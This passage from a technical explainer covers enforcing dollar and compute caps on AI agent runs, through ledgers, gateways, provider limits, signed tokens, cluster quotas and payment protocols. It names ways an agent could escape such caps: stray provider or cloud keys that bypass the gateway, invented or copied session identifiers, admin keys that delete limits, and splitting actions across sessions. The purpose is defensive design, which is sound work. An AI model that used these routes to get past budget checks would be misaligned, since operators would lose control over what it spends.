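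| Reports only through the agent | Nobody can verify the outcome | The ledger adds up internally |

A model API belongs on the second level if it sends usage figures with each reply but offers no way to look up a request whose reply was lost. An organisation's own gateway can prove that it did not forward a request, but if it did forward the request and the reply is missing, it has no more information than the agent. The cap can then still hold if the maximum charge is right, but the software may have to keep the full reservation locked.

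### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang used a model checker to test their main model, a small system with two budget units, two agents and two generation numbers. The checker explored all 16,592 reachable states and found no violation. When it checked a version that refunds money after a timeout, it found an error within a few steps, so the model was detailed enough to expose the mistake that matters most here.

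A second program, written in JavaScript, also reached 16,592 states. This is weak confirmation, because both programs follow the same specification and would share any mistake in it. Both also give each unit a single location by design, so they can't represent a unit that two agents own at once. The written proof has to rule that out. A separate model with 21 states checked how allotments divide and combine.

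The crash tests used two real processes with separate databases, one for the ledger and one for the gateway. The researchers ran ten scenarios and killed a process nine times at chosen moments, such as just before or after the ledger saved a reservation. In one scenario, the gateway accepted a request before a fence took effect and completed it afterwards. An independent checking program found no violations in the ten scenarios, and it flagged the version that refunds after a timeout.

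These tests support the protocol's logic but provide little evidence about its use with real providers. The crash tests also left out agents with two parents and transfers between databases. Zhu and Wang are affiliated with a company that develops agent-governance technology. They have not released the test software, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests. The conclusion that a timeout can't justify a refund doesn't depend on the tests, because it follows from the argument about the two indistinguishable cases.

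### When the network splits

A network partition is a failure that leaves groups of machines unable to reach each other. During a partition, agents on both sides can keep working safely only if each side spends only money that already belongs to it. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing three situations.

Suppose machines P and Q both have a record that one unit of a shared budget is left, and then lose contact. The rule is that either machine may act alone, so if only P receives a request to spend the unit, P must approve it, and the same goes for Q. If both receive a request, each has the same information as if it were the only one to receive one, so both approve and they spend two units when only one was left. Letting the machines decide at random doesn't help, since both can still approve by chance.

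If the network cuts B off from the coordinator while B's call is in doubt, each side has $1.20 of its own. B can keep spending if it can still reach a gateway. Any money in transit between them stays frozen until they reconnect.

If the coordinator concludes that B has crashed, it can't immediately give B's $1.20 to a replacement. B may still be running on the other side of the partition and sending requests, so the gateway must first fence B's old generation. Marking B as inactive in the ledger wouldn't stop those requests. The protocol also requires a final outcome for every call B made, so the coordinator must either wait for the 40-cent call to resolve or write off the 40 cents. Writing off 40 cents to recover $1.20 will often be sensible.

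### Charging the maximum at once

Zhang's Agent libOS handles uncertain outcomes more simply. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol, it releases a full reservation only if it can certify that the operation never started. A missing reply, a timeout or a crashed process never counts as evidence of that. If the outcome remains unclear and no better measurement exists, Agent libOS charges the whole reservation.

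In the ten-dollar run, this would record $7.60 as spent and leave $2.40 available, the same amount as with the 40 cents in quarantine. When the provider reports the 35-cent charge, a quarantine can release the remaining 5 cents, but a maximum charge that nobody corrects leaves them unusable. The uncorrected ledger would also show 5 cents more than the provider's bill, and an auditor would have to work out why. A separate category for doubtful amounts makes such differences easier to explain.

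Agent libOS doesn't resend an operation after a crash if the provider may already have received it. It can ask the provider for the outcome, but only if the developer has installed a specific procedure for doing so. Otherwise the outcome stays marked as unknown, and a long-running task that depends on it stops for human review. This cautious approach also prevents a restart from adding another layer of retries.

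Agent libOS counts a model call once, even if lower-level software sends it several times, and records the attempts as details of that call. A dollar cap based on its counters would therefore need a reservation large enough for all permitted attempts.

### What safety costs

Keeping money locked for calls in doubt reduces how many calls a budget can cover. For example, if calls cost 6.9 cents on average and each reserves 52 cents, a $20 budget covers about 290 calls when every call settles. If 1% of calls stay in doubt permanently, it covers about 270. If 20% do, it covers only about 125, because each of those calls locks up more than seven times the average cost of a call.

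The effect is much stronger during an outage. If every call times out, a $10 budget allows 19 attempts before all but 12 cents is in quarantine. The run then stops, perhaps without having cost anything. This is better for an unattended agent than automatic refunds, which would let the run continue without anyone knowing what it was spending.

An attacker can also lock up the budget. Zhu and Wang point out that a compromised agent can start operations and prevent them from finishing, which uses up its allotment without breaking any rule. They recommend limiting how much one child can reserve and having a human decide about doubtful amounts that are large or long-standing. As with other cost attacks, separate allotments limit the damage.

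The operator can reduce the loss by making reservations smaller, retrying less often and using services that can report the outcome of a past request. Such services matter most for large purchases. Writing off the 52 cents locked up by a doubtful model call may cost less than investigating it, but when a doubtful order for rented computers locks up $500, it is worth having a supplier that can confirm whether the order went through.

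## Where a cap is enforced, and how each call is tied to its run

A ledger can stop a call only if software checks it before the provider processes the call. This check can happen in the agent's program, at a gateway, or at the provider. The software must also identify which run the call belongs to, which gets harder as the check moves away from the agent.

### Three places for the check

| | In the agent's program | At a gateway | At the provider |
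|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The agent, its task and its current step, for calls that use the checking code | Every request sent through the gateway, with its key and any identifiers | Every request on the account and the actual charges, but nothing bought elsewhere |
| Who can bypass it | Any code that can read the provider's key | Anyone with a key that the provider accepts directly | Anyone with administrator rights or an account elsewhere |
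| How fast it acts | Before the call, almost instantly | Before the call, after a short network trip | Often minutes after the spending |
| What happens when it fails | A crash can erase the count | Either all calls stop or all go through unchecked | The customer pays for the excess |

A check inside the agent's program is usually a wrapper, a function that the program calls instead of calling the provider directly. The wrapper has access to the agent's state, so when the balance is low it can do something milder than refuse the call, such as switch to a cheaper model. But it covers only the calls that go through it. A coding agent that can run commands can start a script that sends requests straight to the provider, using the API key on the machine. This can happen by accident, for example when an agent tests an application whose built-in chatbot makes paid calls.

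A gateway receives the model name, prompt and output limit of every request, which is all it needs to calculate a reservation. The provider charges nothing for a request that the gateway never forwards, so a refusal protects the budget even though the agent has already sent the request. Khan objects that refusals at the network come this late, and his example is ATXP, a payment service that gives each agent a wallet and returns an error once the wallet is empty.

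The provider has the best information about spending but the worst about runs, because it normally has no record of which calls belong to the same run. Its limit covers every key on the account but can't count what the agents spend with a second provider.

### Why an agent should hold no provider key

A gateway can hold a run to its budget only if the agents have no other way to reach the provider. The gateway usually keeps the provider's key and gives each agent a different key that only the gateway accepts. If someone steals an agent's key, the thief's calls still count against the same cap, and the operator can cancel that key without interrupting other runs.

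Anthropic's gateway for its Claude apps works roughly this way, with a cap for each developer. By default it forwards all requests with one shared credential, so the provider's bill lists all spending under that credential, and only the gateway's records show what each developer spent.

Removing the model provider's key may not stop an agent from bypassing the gateway. In the $14,000 theft described earlier, the attackers reached Claude through Amazon credentials, and an agent that holds such credentials could do the same. An agent might also find a working key in a file it is editing. Operators can reduce this risk by blocking all connections from the agents' machines except those to the gateway.

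Administrator keys are a bigger danger because they can remove the limit itself. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* API reference documents a single request that deletes an organisation's hard limit. An agent that manages a company's cloud settings could plausibly hold such a key.

Zhu and Wang apply the same rule to the ledger. In their design, agents can propose calls, but only trusted software can create, settle or refund budget. Otherwise, an agent could send every call through the gateway and then refund itself.

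### How far a late check can overshoot

Many checks add up only the calls that have finished, and allow a new call if that total is below the cap. Let B be the cap, n the largest number of calls that can be open at once, and m the most that one call can cost. Now consider the last call that the check allows. At that moment the finished calls have cost some amount s, which is less than B, and at most n calls are open, including the new one. No further call starts, so the run spends at most s + n·m. The overshoot is therefore at most

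s + n·m − B,

which is less than n·m.

Suppose a run has spent $9.99 of its $10.00 cap, and 20 subagents each want to make a call that can cost 40 cents. All 20 check the total before any call finishes, so all 20 pass. Together they can spend $8.00, which brings the run to $17.99, $7.99 over the cap. With one call at a time, the overshoot stays below 40 cents, so a developer who tests the check with a single agent will see only a small excess.

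Adding the new call's maximum cost to the check reduces the overshoot only slightly. The condition becomes s + m ≤ B, and the worst overshoot falls from just under n·m to (n − 1)·m. With $9.99 spent, the check now refuses every new call. With $9.60 spent, it can still allow a 40-cent call from each of the 20 agents, which would bring the run to $17.60. Only reservations remove the overshoot, because they also count the other open calls.

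An operator who must use a late check can lower its threshold. In this example, guaranteeing a $10 limit would require a $2 threshold, because the open calls could add another $8. Allowing only two open calls at a time would raise the possible threshold to $9.20.

The formula also covers slow reporting if n includes calls that have finished but don't yet appear in the total. If 20 agents each make one 40-cent call a minute and charges take ten minutes to appear, the run can spend about $80 before the check reacts.

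### Khan's comparison of runtimes

In the test with a cap of 2 cents, Khan counted how many runs went over the cap. A second version, with a cap of 0.54 cents, shows how far they went over. An agent again worked on a task that led it to retry a failing step, this time with three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Khan ran each combination ten times with the models' randomness turned off. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

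| What limited the run | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, at a LiteLLM gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
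| Reservation, Python simulation | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Reservation, Khan's Rust library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The CrewAI runs with Claude Haiku cost 7.5 cents on average, about 14 times the cap. The step counter worked correctly, but the agent spent that much within its five allowed iterations, so the counter never triggered. With Llama, the counter never triggered because the model kept producing malformed tool calls and CrewAI stopped before reaching the limit.

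The exact percentages for step counters mean little, since a number of steps doesn't correspond to a fixed sum of money. With a cap of 5.4 cents, the same LangGraph and AutoGen runs would have stayed within it, and the CrewAI runs would have reached 140% of it. The percentages also depend heavily on the setup. In a separate set of runs with no cap, Claude Haiku stopped by itself after three steps and spent 66% of the 0.54 cents.

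Both cost checks let through one call too many, as the formula predicts for a single agent. The excess looks large because one call used much of this tiny cap. With a $20 cap, one extra call of the same size would hardly be noticeable, but 20 parallel agents could each add one. Khan wrote the in-program check himself and modelled it on a tool called AgentGuard, so its result applies to that type of check, not to AgentGuard itself.

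The Rust library never exceeded the cap, but it left most of the money unspent. With Claude Haiku it refused every call, so the agent did no work, but it did not wrongly refuse any calls in the 160 runs with varying randomness described earlier. The Python simulation also reserved money, but it underestimated the cost of prompts with tools and exceeded the cap with two of the three models.

### One count for several processes

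When a system runs in several processes, its designers also have to decide where to keep the count of spending. Microsoft encountered this problem while building TokenOps, an open-source system that wraps model calls and checks a run's spending before each one. In one test setup, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process. Both agents used the same run identifier, and the run had a $2 budget. But each process kept its own count in memory, starting at zero, so the run could spend $4. The code passed every test despite this bug. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count to a shared ledger that both agents read and update.

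TokenOps can use that ledger in two ways. In strict mode, each process reads the shared store before every call, which adds one network trip, and refuses the call if the store is unreachable. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and reports the true cost to the store just after the call. This is faster, but the copy can be out of date, and calls missing from it add to n in the overshoot formula.

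A check that fails open lets calls through when it can't read the shared count. A process that kept using its local copy during an outage would in effect fail open, and several such processes would recreate the original bug. Strict mode is worth the added delay when a cap has to hold, because a model call usually takes far longer than a network trip. Allotments are another option, since a process can spend its allotment using only local checks.

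Even a strict read does not reserve any of the budget. In Microsoft's published code example, the wrapper checks the budget first and records the call in the ledger afterwards, so two agents could both pass the check before either call is recorded, unless the ledger has a further safeguard.

To help a run finish within its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the output limit or halts the run. After a halt, it refuses every call in that run until an operator resumes the run. All of these decisions follow fixed rules, so an agent can't override them with persuasive text.

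In 27 trials, these policies reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared TokenOps only with having no controls, so the trials can't show how much a plain spending cap would have achieved. A run without a cap could also count as a failure just for overspending. Much of the saving may come from cheaper models and shorter prompts, which may have made the answers worse, and a cost policy can't measure that.

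### LiteLLM's session budgets

A gateway can count spending by run if each request carries an identifier. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* documents such a feature. An operator can limit an agent to, say, 25 calls and $5 per session. The caller puts a session identifier in a header, a labelled field sent with the request, and LiteLLM keeps a total for each identifier. Many gateways count spending by key instead, and Microsoft argues that gateways can't control a run for this reason, since the run may use several keys, processes and providers.

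LiteLLM's documented session budget checks the total before each call and adds the cost after each successful one, so a session can exceed its cap. LiteLLM's sample error message shows a session that had spent $5.0032 of $5.00. With parallel subagents, the excess could be much larger. Microsoft's references mention a spend reservation feature in LiteLLM, so newer versions may be able to prevent this overspending. A cancelled call that the provider still charges for might not be added to the total.

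Session totals also expire after one hour by default. If the hour starts at the first call, an eight-hour run with a $5 limit could spend $40. Operators can change the expiry time, which should be longer than the longest possible run if the cap is meant to cover whole runs.

### Spending limits at the provider

The large providers now let customers set monthly limits, though they differ in what happens at the limit.

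| Provider | What the limit covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | A notification, or rejected requests if the customer turns on a hard limit |
| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | Rejected requests |
| Google, Gemini API | A project | Blocked use, after a delay |
| Mistral AI | A workspace | Rejected requests |

The OpenAI details come from OpenAI's *Spend limits*, as of August 2026, and the Anthropic details from Anthropic's *Rate limits*. According to Mistral AI's *Usage limits*, requests to a blocked workspace fail until the next billing period or the customer raises the limit. None of these limits applies to a single key or a single run.

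They also take effect late. OpenAI warns that it can process a small amount of extra usage before a limit takes effect. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes and makes users responsible for what they spend in that time. The 20 agents in the earlier example could spend their $80 during such a delay.

Google Cloud has a similar feature that also covers other services. IT Brief UK reports that the preview version's caps apply to the Gemini API, Agent Platform and two services for running code, and that fixed commitment fees continue after a cap takes effect. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says the caps reset when the next budget period begins, usually on the first of the month. Because cost reports arrive late, Google Cloud advises customers to set the budget slightly below their absolute limit. The size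 of that margin depends on how fast their agents can spend.

Published descriptions of OpenAI's project limits differ, so customers should check the current rules. According to OpenAI's settings page in May 2024, as quoted by Willison (2024), the company would reject requests beyond a project's monthly limit. The forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes other OpenAI wording, under which a project budget only triggered alerts and requests continued.

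OpenAI and LiteLLM both return error 429 when a budget runs out, but 429 is also the usual code for a rate limit. Software that retries every 429 could keep retrying until the next month, so it should read the more specific code that comes with the error. Anthropic returns error 400 instead, which client software is less likely to retry.

A provider's limit can approximate a cap on one run if the operator creates a separate project or workspace for that run. However, the limit resets each month, so a run that starts on 31 October gets a new budget the next day. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes an interface, now in early access preview, for setting organisation and workspace limits, so software could soon manage them automatically. For most operators, though, a provider limit is best as a backstop. It should be high enough not to interfere with normal runs and low enough that the company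 can afford the loss if the gateway fails.

### Run and parent identifiers

Attribution means tying each call to the agent that made it and to the run whose budget it counts against. The simplest method is to send identifiers with the call. A request from subagent A1 could carry identifiers for the run, for A1 and for its parent, A. The ledger can then follow the delegation tree from A1 to A and up to the root, and charge whichever balances the design requires. TokenOps labels every call with its run, agent and step, so an operator can see which branch spent the money.

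Identifiers often get lost when work moves between programs. If A starts A1 by placing a job in a queue or running a shell script, the identifiers reach A1 only if each program in between copies them. A call without an identifier should fail, since otherwise it counts against no budget. LiteLLM has one setting that rejects calls an agent makes without a session identifier, and another that rejects calls made to an agent without one. The second suits agents that should work only as subagents.

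An agent can supply a false identifier even when one is required. An agent that invents a new session identifier gets a new budget, and one that copies another run's identifier spends that run's money. Within a run, A1 could claim to be its sibling and use up the sibling's allotment. A faulty program can cause the same problems by accident, for example by generating a new identifier whenever it restarts.

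The gateway can prevent this by identifying the agent from its key. When A creates A1, trusted software issues a new key and records that it belongs to a child of A in that run. The gateway then looks up the key on every call and ignores what the agent claims about itself. A1 can still pass its key to another program, but the gateway charges that program's calls to the same run. Agents must also be unable to request keys for new runs, or they could escape the old budget.

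### Signed tokens that can only narrow

Looking up a key requires contact with the system that issued it, which is awkward when a subagent belongs to another company. A signed token contains its own permissions. The issuer signs the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, a design for such tokens. Each delegation adds a signed block to the token, and a block can only narrow the permissions in the blocks before it. In one example, the root gives an orchestrator all tools, a budget of $5.00 and permission for three delegations. The orchestrator gives a research agent only search and browsing, with a budget of $0.50. The research agent then gives a short-lived subagent only search, with a budget of $0.10. If the subagent adds a block that raises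 its budget to $0.20, the service that receives the token rejects it.

These checks have little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and in ten test runs with a live model the protocol took up 0.086% of the total time. Prakash also tried to misuse tokens 600 times, and the protocol rejected every attempt. These were six attacks repeated 100 times each, so they are closer to six tests than to 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks but missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated purpose. None of the attacks tried to spend the same budget twice.

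The protocol would not have stopped that attack. Prakash states that the budget in a token is a ceiling and not a running balance, and leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents. When an agent presents its token, the receiving service checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't add up earlier spending. A token for 50 cents could therefore accompany 100 calls at 10 cents each, for a total of $10.

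Suppose a parent with a $1 token gives each of two children a $1 token. Neither token exceeds the parent's, so both are valid. The children can present them to different services at the same moment, and each service will find a valid signature and enough budget. Copying one token has the same effect, because the copy carries the same signature. As Zhu and Wang point out, two children can hold the same permission when only one of them may use the last unit of budget. The signature proves that the parent granted the dollar, but the services need a shared record to tell whether it has already been spent.

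Tokens and ledgers work well together because a chained token lists all the agents between the root and the caller, and a gateway needs that list to charge every ancestor. Prakash prefers tokens that expire within an hour to a system for cancelling them, so a token can remain valid after the agent's budget has run out. The gateway must refuse even a valid token when the ledger shows no money left.

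A signature alone also doesn't prove whether a short-lived subagent or its parent acted. The parent generates the subagent's private key and could keep a copy to sign as the subagent. The charge still belongs to the same run, but an investigator might blame the wrong agent.

### Keeping the session's state at the gateway

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that the gateway hold the permissions and track what the agents have already done. This preprint by an independent researcher deals mainly with data theft and other harmful actions, but its rules include budgets. Each session starts with six ceilings, which cover computing cost, delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible actions, data sensitivity and combinations of actions across different domains. The ceilings can only fall as work passes down the chain, and no agent can change them.

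Every tool call goes through the gateway, which blocks the call if it can't verify the agent's authority or write to its evidence log. Muruaga argues that the model can't get around the gateway by wording its output differently, because an action the gateway hasn't approved never reaches the service. This holds only if the agents have no other credentials or network routes.

Unlike a token with a ceiling, this design counts past spending. A child starts with its parent's spending already counted against the ceiling. If the ceiling is $10 and the parent has spent $4, the child has $6 left. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can cause never increases from parent to child.

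However, the proof covers only a single chain of agents, and the inheritance rule alone does not cap the combined spending of siblings. If a parent with a $10 cap creates two children after spending $4, both start with $4 on their record and each may spend another $6, so the run could reach $16. Preventing this requires one cost counter for the whole session that the gateway checks and updates in a single step. Muruaga does require the gateway to handle simultaneous requests one at a time, but the purpose is to detect forbidden combinations of actions.

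The tests included 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and all had the expected result. In a separate test of budget exhaustion, the gateway blocked the third transfer when the limit was two. The gateway's check took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, excluding network time. All the benchmarks were synthetic. The system keeps no record across sessions, so when an attacker in one test split a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions, the gateway allowed both parts. Splitting spending between sessions would also get around a budget that resets with each session, so the operator has to control who can open a session.

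## Limiting computers, cloud services and purchases

A gateway for model calls can't count money that an agent spends elsewhere. The DN42 agent ran up its $6,531 bill by renting computers. An agent with a command line can also run programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for code), send work to its owner's GPUs (the processors that run most AI models), call paid services and place orders.

Paid services are the easiest of these to add to the root budget because the same gateway can hold their credentials and reserve the listed price before each call. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends this kind of check before the call and outside the agent's loop. Computers are harder to add because they keep costing money after the request that started them.

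### Control groups on one machine

Linux control groups were an earlier example of charging every ancestor. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the official documentation, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. This makes control groups suitable for code that nobody has reviewed. If A1's sandbox starts in A1's group, every compiler, test and background server it launches stays there, even if the code has no budget controls of its own.

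The operator creates a group for the ten-dollar run, a group for A inside it, and a group for A1 inside A's. A also needs an inner group for its own programs, because a group can generally divide memory among inner groups only if it contains no processes itself. If a test in A1's group uses 30 seconds of processor time, the counters for A1, A and the run all rise by 30 seconds. A limit on an outer group applies even if the inner groups allow more.

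| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | Processor time in each short period | The group's programs wait for the next period |
| memory.max | Memory in use at one moment | Linux tries to free memory, then kills a program |
| pids.max | Processes and threads at one moment | Attempts to start another one fail |

None of these settings limits a run's total processor time. If cpu.max allows two processors' worth of time, an eight-hour run can use up to 16 processor-hours. To enforce a smaller total, a supervising program outside the sandbox has to read the group's cumulative counter and stop the group when the counter reaches the cap. The group can then exceed the cap by at most the permitted rate multiplied by the delay between reaching the cap and stopping. With two processors and a ten-second delay, that is 20 processor-seconds.

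The groups also let the supervisor find and stop orphaned jobs, which keep running after the agent that started them has ended. Suppose A1 starts a web server for a test and then crashes. Linux gives the server a new parent process, so a search for A1's children will miss it, but the server remains in A1's group. The group's "populated" field stays at 1 as long as the group or any group inside it has a live process. If the field is still 1 after A1 has ended, the supervisor can write 1 to a file called cgroup.kill, and Linux kills every process in the group and the groups inside it, including processes that are just starting. If a person needs to decide first whether to kill them, the supervisor can freeze the group instead. Frozen processes use no processor time but keep their memory.

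This accounting misses work that another program does for the agent. If A1 asks a container service already running on the machine to start a program, the program starts in that service's group. Similarly, when a shared model server on the owner's GPUs does the computation, A1's group records little except the time spent sending the request. The operator needs the gateway's token counts to divide the server's time among runs.

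### Quotas and GPU-minutes on a cluster

A control group covers one machine. On a cluster, a scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines and can limit jobs by project or account.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, lets administrators set quotas for each namespace, a named division of the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, an administrator can limit a namespace to four GPUs, and the system refuses requests beyond that with error 403. The quota counts the GPUs requested at one moment, whether or not programs use them. It doesn't limit the total over time, so a namespace could hold four GPUs for a week, or 672 GPU-hours, without exceeding it. Namespaces don't nest, so agents that share one draw on a common pool, with no separate limit for each branch of subagents.

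An agent may not notice that it has hit the quota. If it creates a Deployment, an instruction to keep a set number of copies of a program running, the request succeeds even when the remaining quota is too small for all the copies. Only the Deployment's status shows that some are missing.

Lowering a quota doesn't stop programs that are already running. An administrator can prepare for orphaned jobs by giving each run its own namespace, since deleting the namespace removes the jobs in it. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and an administrator can also set a quota that counts only pods without a deadline. Setting that quota to zero forces every new pod to have a deadline.

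Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, comes closer to a root budget because its accounts nest and it can limit total use. *Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes a setting called GrpTRESMins, which limits the total minutes of a resource, such as GPUs, that all past, present and future jobs of an account and its child accounts can use.

Suppose a run has a limit of 20,000 GPU-minutes and has used 19,000. An agent submits a job that needs eight GPUs for up to three hours, or 1,440 GPU-minutes. According to SchedMD, Slurm by default starts the job and kills it when the account reaches the limit, after 125 minutes if nothing else is running. In "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the limit. The three-hour job would have to wait, but a two-hour job could start because it needs at most 960 GPU-minutes. Safe mode works like a reservation for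 a model call, except that the maximum is set by the job's time limit instead of the call's output limit.

A related setting, GrpTRESRunMins, caps the combined time limits of running jobs. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* gives the example of a 120 GPU-hour limit, which allows one five-day job or thirty four-hour jobs at once. Jobs that finish make room for new ones, so the setting doesn't cap the total GPU time used.

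Several details can weaken the GPU-minute cap:

- Slurm can gradually forget past use. With a half-life of seven days, a limit of 20,000 GPU-minutes allows about 33 GPU-hours a day indefinitely. A cap on a whole run needs this decay switched off.
- A limit on one type of GPU doesn't apply to a job that requests GPUs without naming a type, even if Slurm gives it that type.
- The limit depends on a particular scheduling plug-in, so a cluster that uses another one doesn't enforce it.

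Users have also reported that the cap failed in practice. In a 2023 thread on the slurm-users mailing list, *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, a user found that Slurm blocked new jobs at the limit but didn't stop running ones. Someone replied that Slurm probably adds a job's use to its database only when the job ends. Another user reported on the SchedMD mailing list that new jobs still started after the limit, even with safe mode on and decay off. Either report may describe a configuration mistake, but an operator should test the cap with a limit of a few GPU-minutes before relying on it.

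Slurm jobs belong to an account, so they remain after the agent that submitted them ends. If the run has its own account, the operator can find every leftover job there. Deleting the account's record in the accounting database immediately cancels its running and waiting jobs, whereas lowering its limit doesn't stop running jobs.

### From GPU-hours to money

A limit in GPU-minutes can be converted to a spending limit using the price per GPU-hour. In January 2026, AWS raised its price for reserving a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, or from about $4.33 to $4.98 per GPU-hour. The 20,000 GPU-minutes in the example are 333 GPU-hours, which would have cost $1,442 at the old price and $1,658 at the new one. As with a token limit, the conversion therefore needs an up-to-date price.

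The conversion assumes that all eight GPUs are busy. If a job uses only one and the others sit idle, each GPU-hour of work costs the full $39.80. For rented machines, the ledger should count the hours of the whole machine. An organisation with its own GPUs can set an internal price based on its hardware and electricity costs, or keep the limit in GPU-hours.

### Cloud budgets and late bills

A "budget" in a cloud provider's settings often only triggers a warning. AWS updates the data in AWS Budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before it sends any notice. In its best-practices guide, AWS promises only to refresh billing data at least once a day. If the DN42 agent's charges had built up evenly over 24 hours, it would have spent about $3,270 in a 12-hour gap between updates.

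AWS also offers alerts based on forecasts, but these need about five weeks of usage data, so they can't protect an account that an operator has just opened for one run.

Besides sending a message, a budget can apply a policy that forbids new resources, or act on particular virtual machines and databases, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*. The customer chooses whether this happens automatically or waits for approval. The action still depends on the late billing data, and a policy against new machines doesn't turn off existing ones. If a stopped machine belongs to an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a set number of machines running, AWS restarts it or launches a replacement, so the operator needs a second action that removes the group's permission to start machines.

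The Google Cloud spend caps described earlier do stop use, but each covers only one service in one project. Their public preview began on 27 July 2026, according to *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a Japanese reseller's blog post by 武井 (Takei). The post's list of supported services leaves out virtual machines, so these caps wouldn't have stopped an agent like the one in the DN42 case. Customers who buy through a reseller can't use the caps.

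Google Cloud doesn't delete data or resources when a cap takes effect. This makes the feature safer to switch on, but leaves whatever the agent created for someone to clean up.

Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (August 2026) reported similar monthly limits for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies. These limits temporarily stop an agent's API calls. Google's Gemini API limits have a ten-minute delay, which can matter. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all the API keys, a rate at which a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

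### Renting machines by lease

A cap on spending for rented machines has to be enforced before the bill arrives, which is possible because the hourly price is known in advance. The operator can keep the cloud credentials in a small service, a broker, and have agents request machines through it. Before starting a machine, the broker reserves the cost of a fixed rental period, or lease. If a machine costs $4 an hour and an agent requests one for up to three hours, the broker reserves $12 for the machine and perhaps $1 for storage and data transfer. It shuts the machine down after three hours unless the agent has renewed the lease with a new reservation.

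Leases also help remove orphaned machines. The broker labels each machine with its run and agent, and a clean-up program regularly compares the machines in the cloud account with the open leases. It deletes any machine without a valid lease, along with its disks, which can keep costing money after the machine stops. The clean-up program has to run separately from the agents and search every region where they can rent machines. Using a separate cloud account for each run simplifies the search, because everything in the account belongs to that run.

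The $1 for data transfer is the weak part of this reservation because an agent can exceed it by sending large amounts of data out of the cloud. The broker should therefore also limit network traffic or price the lease at the machine's full network capacity. A machine also shouldn't carry credentials that let it rent others, because an agent working on it can use them to rent machines without the broker.

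### Balances, cards and signed mandates

Purchases differ from computing time because a seller outside the operator's control sets the price and takes the money. Common payment methods limit spending in different ways.

A prepaid balance is the simplest limit. If agents share an account with $50 and no credit, the seller can stop serving them when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups remove this protection, and a seller that deducts charges late may let the balance fall below zero.

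A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for one purpose, such as a single purchase of up to $50. When the seller requests approval, the issuer sets the amount aside, much as money is reserved in a ledger for a model call. The final charge can differ from the approved amount, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. If the agent leaves a subscription active after the run, a single-use card also prevents most automatic renewal charges, but the customer may still owe the money under the subscription's terms.

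The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced with payment companies in September 2025, records what a user has allowed an agent to buy. In the first version, the user signs a document called a mandate. If the user is present for the purchase, the mandate lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy alone, the user signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as the kind of product, a price limit and an expiry date. Sellers and banks can later use the signature to show what the user authorised.

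x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, is meant for small automatic payments to websites and APIs. The agent requests something, and the server answers with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server or a payment service checks the signature and collects the money.

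The price arrives before the payment, so the software can reserve the exact amount. In the common form of x402, a signed payment can go through only once, so it works like an idempotency key. If the reply is lost, an agent can safely resend the same payment but shouldn't sign a new one.

| Method | Does one limit cover a parent and its subagents? |
|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | Yes, if all of them use the same balance and it doesn't refill |
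| Single-use card | No, each card limits one purchase |
| AP2 mandate | Only if someone counts all purchases made under it |
| x402 wallet | Yes, if all of them use the same wallet and it doesn't refill |

Limits on separate cards add up, as separate limits for agents do, so together they can exceed the root budget. To prevent this, all the cards can draw on one account with a fixed balance, or the software that issues them can reserve each card's full limit from the root budget.

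Like the signed tokens described earlier, a signed mandate can be copied and used more than once. If two subagents use copies of a mandate for one $200 purchase at different shops at the same moment, the user may pay $400. To prevent this, a party that sees both purchases, such as the bank or the operator's payment service, must check whether the mandate has already been used.

In x402, two subagents that share a wallet can also sign payments that together exceed its balance. The second transfer then fails, so the owner can't overspend, but a server that delivered before collecting payment may go unpaid.

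AESP addresses delegation most directly of the payment protocols discussed so far, because it reserves a subagent's limits from the parent's budget. An operator can get the same result with the other methods by keeping cards, wallets and signing keys in a payment service that checks the root ledger before each purchase. Agents ask this service to make purchases and never hold the cards, wallets or keys themselves.

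### Putting the meters under one budget

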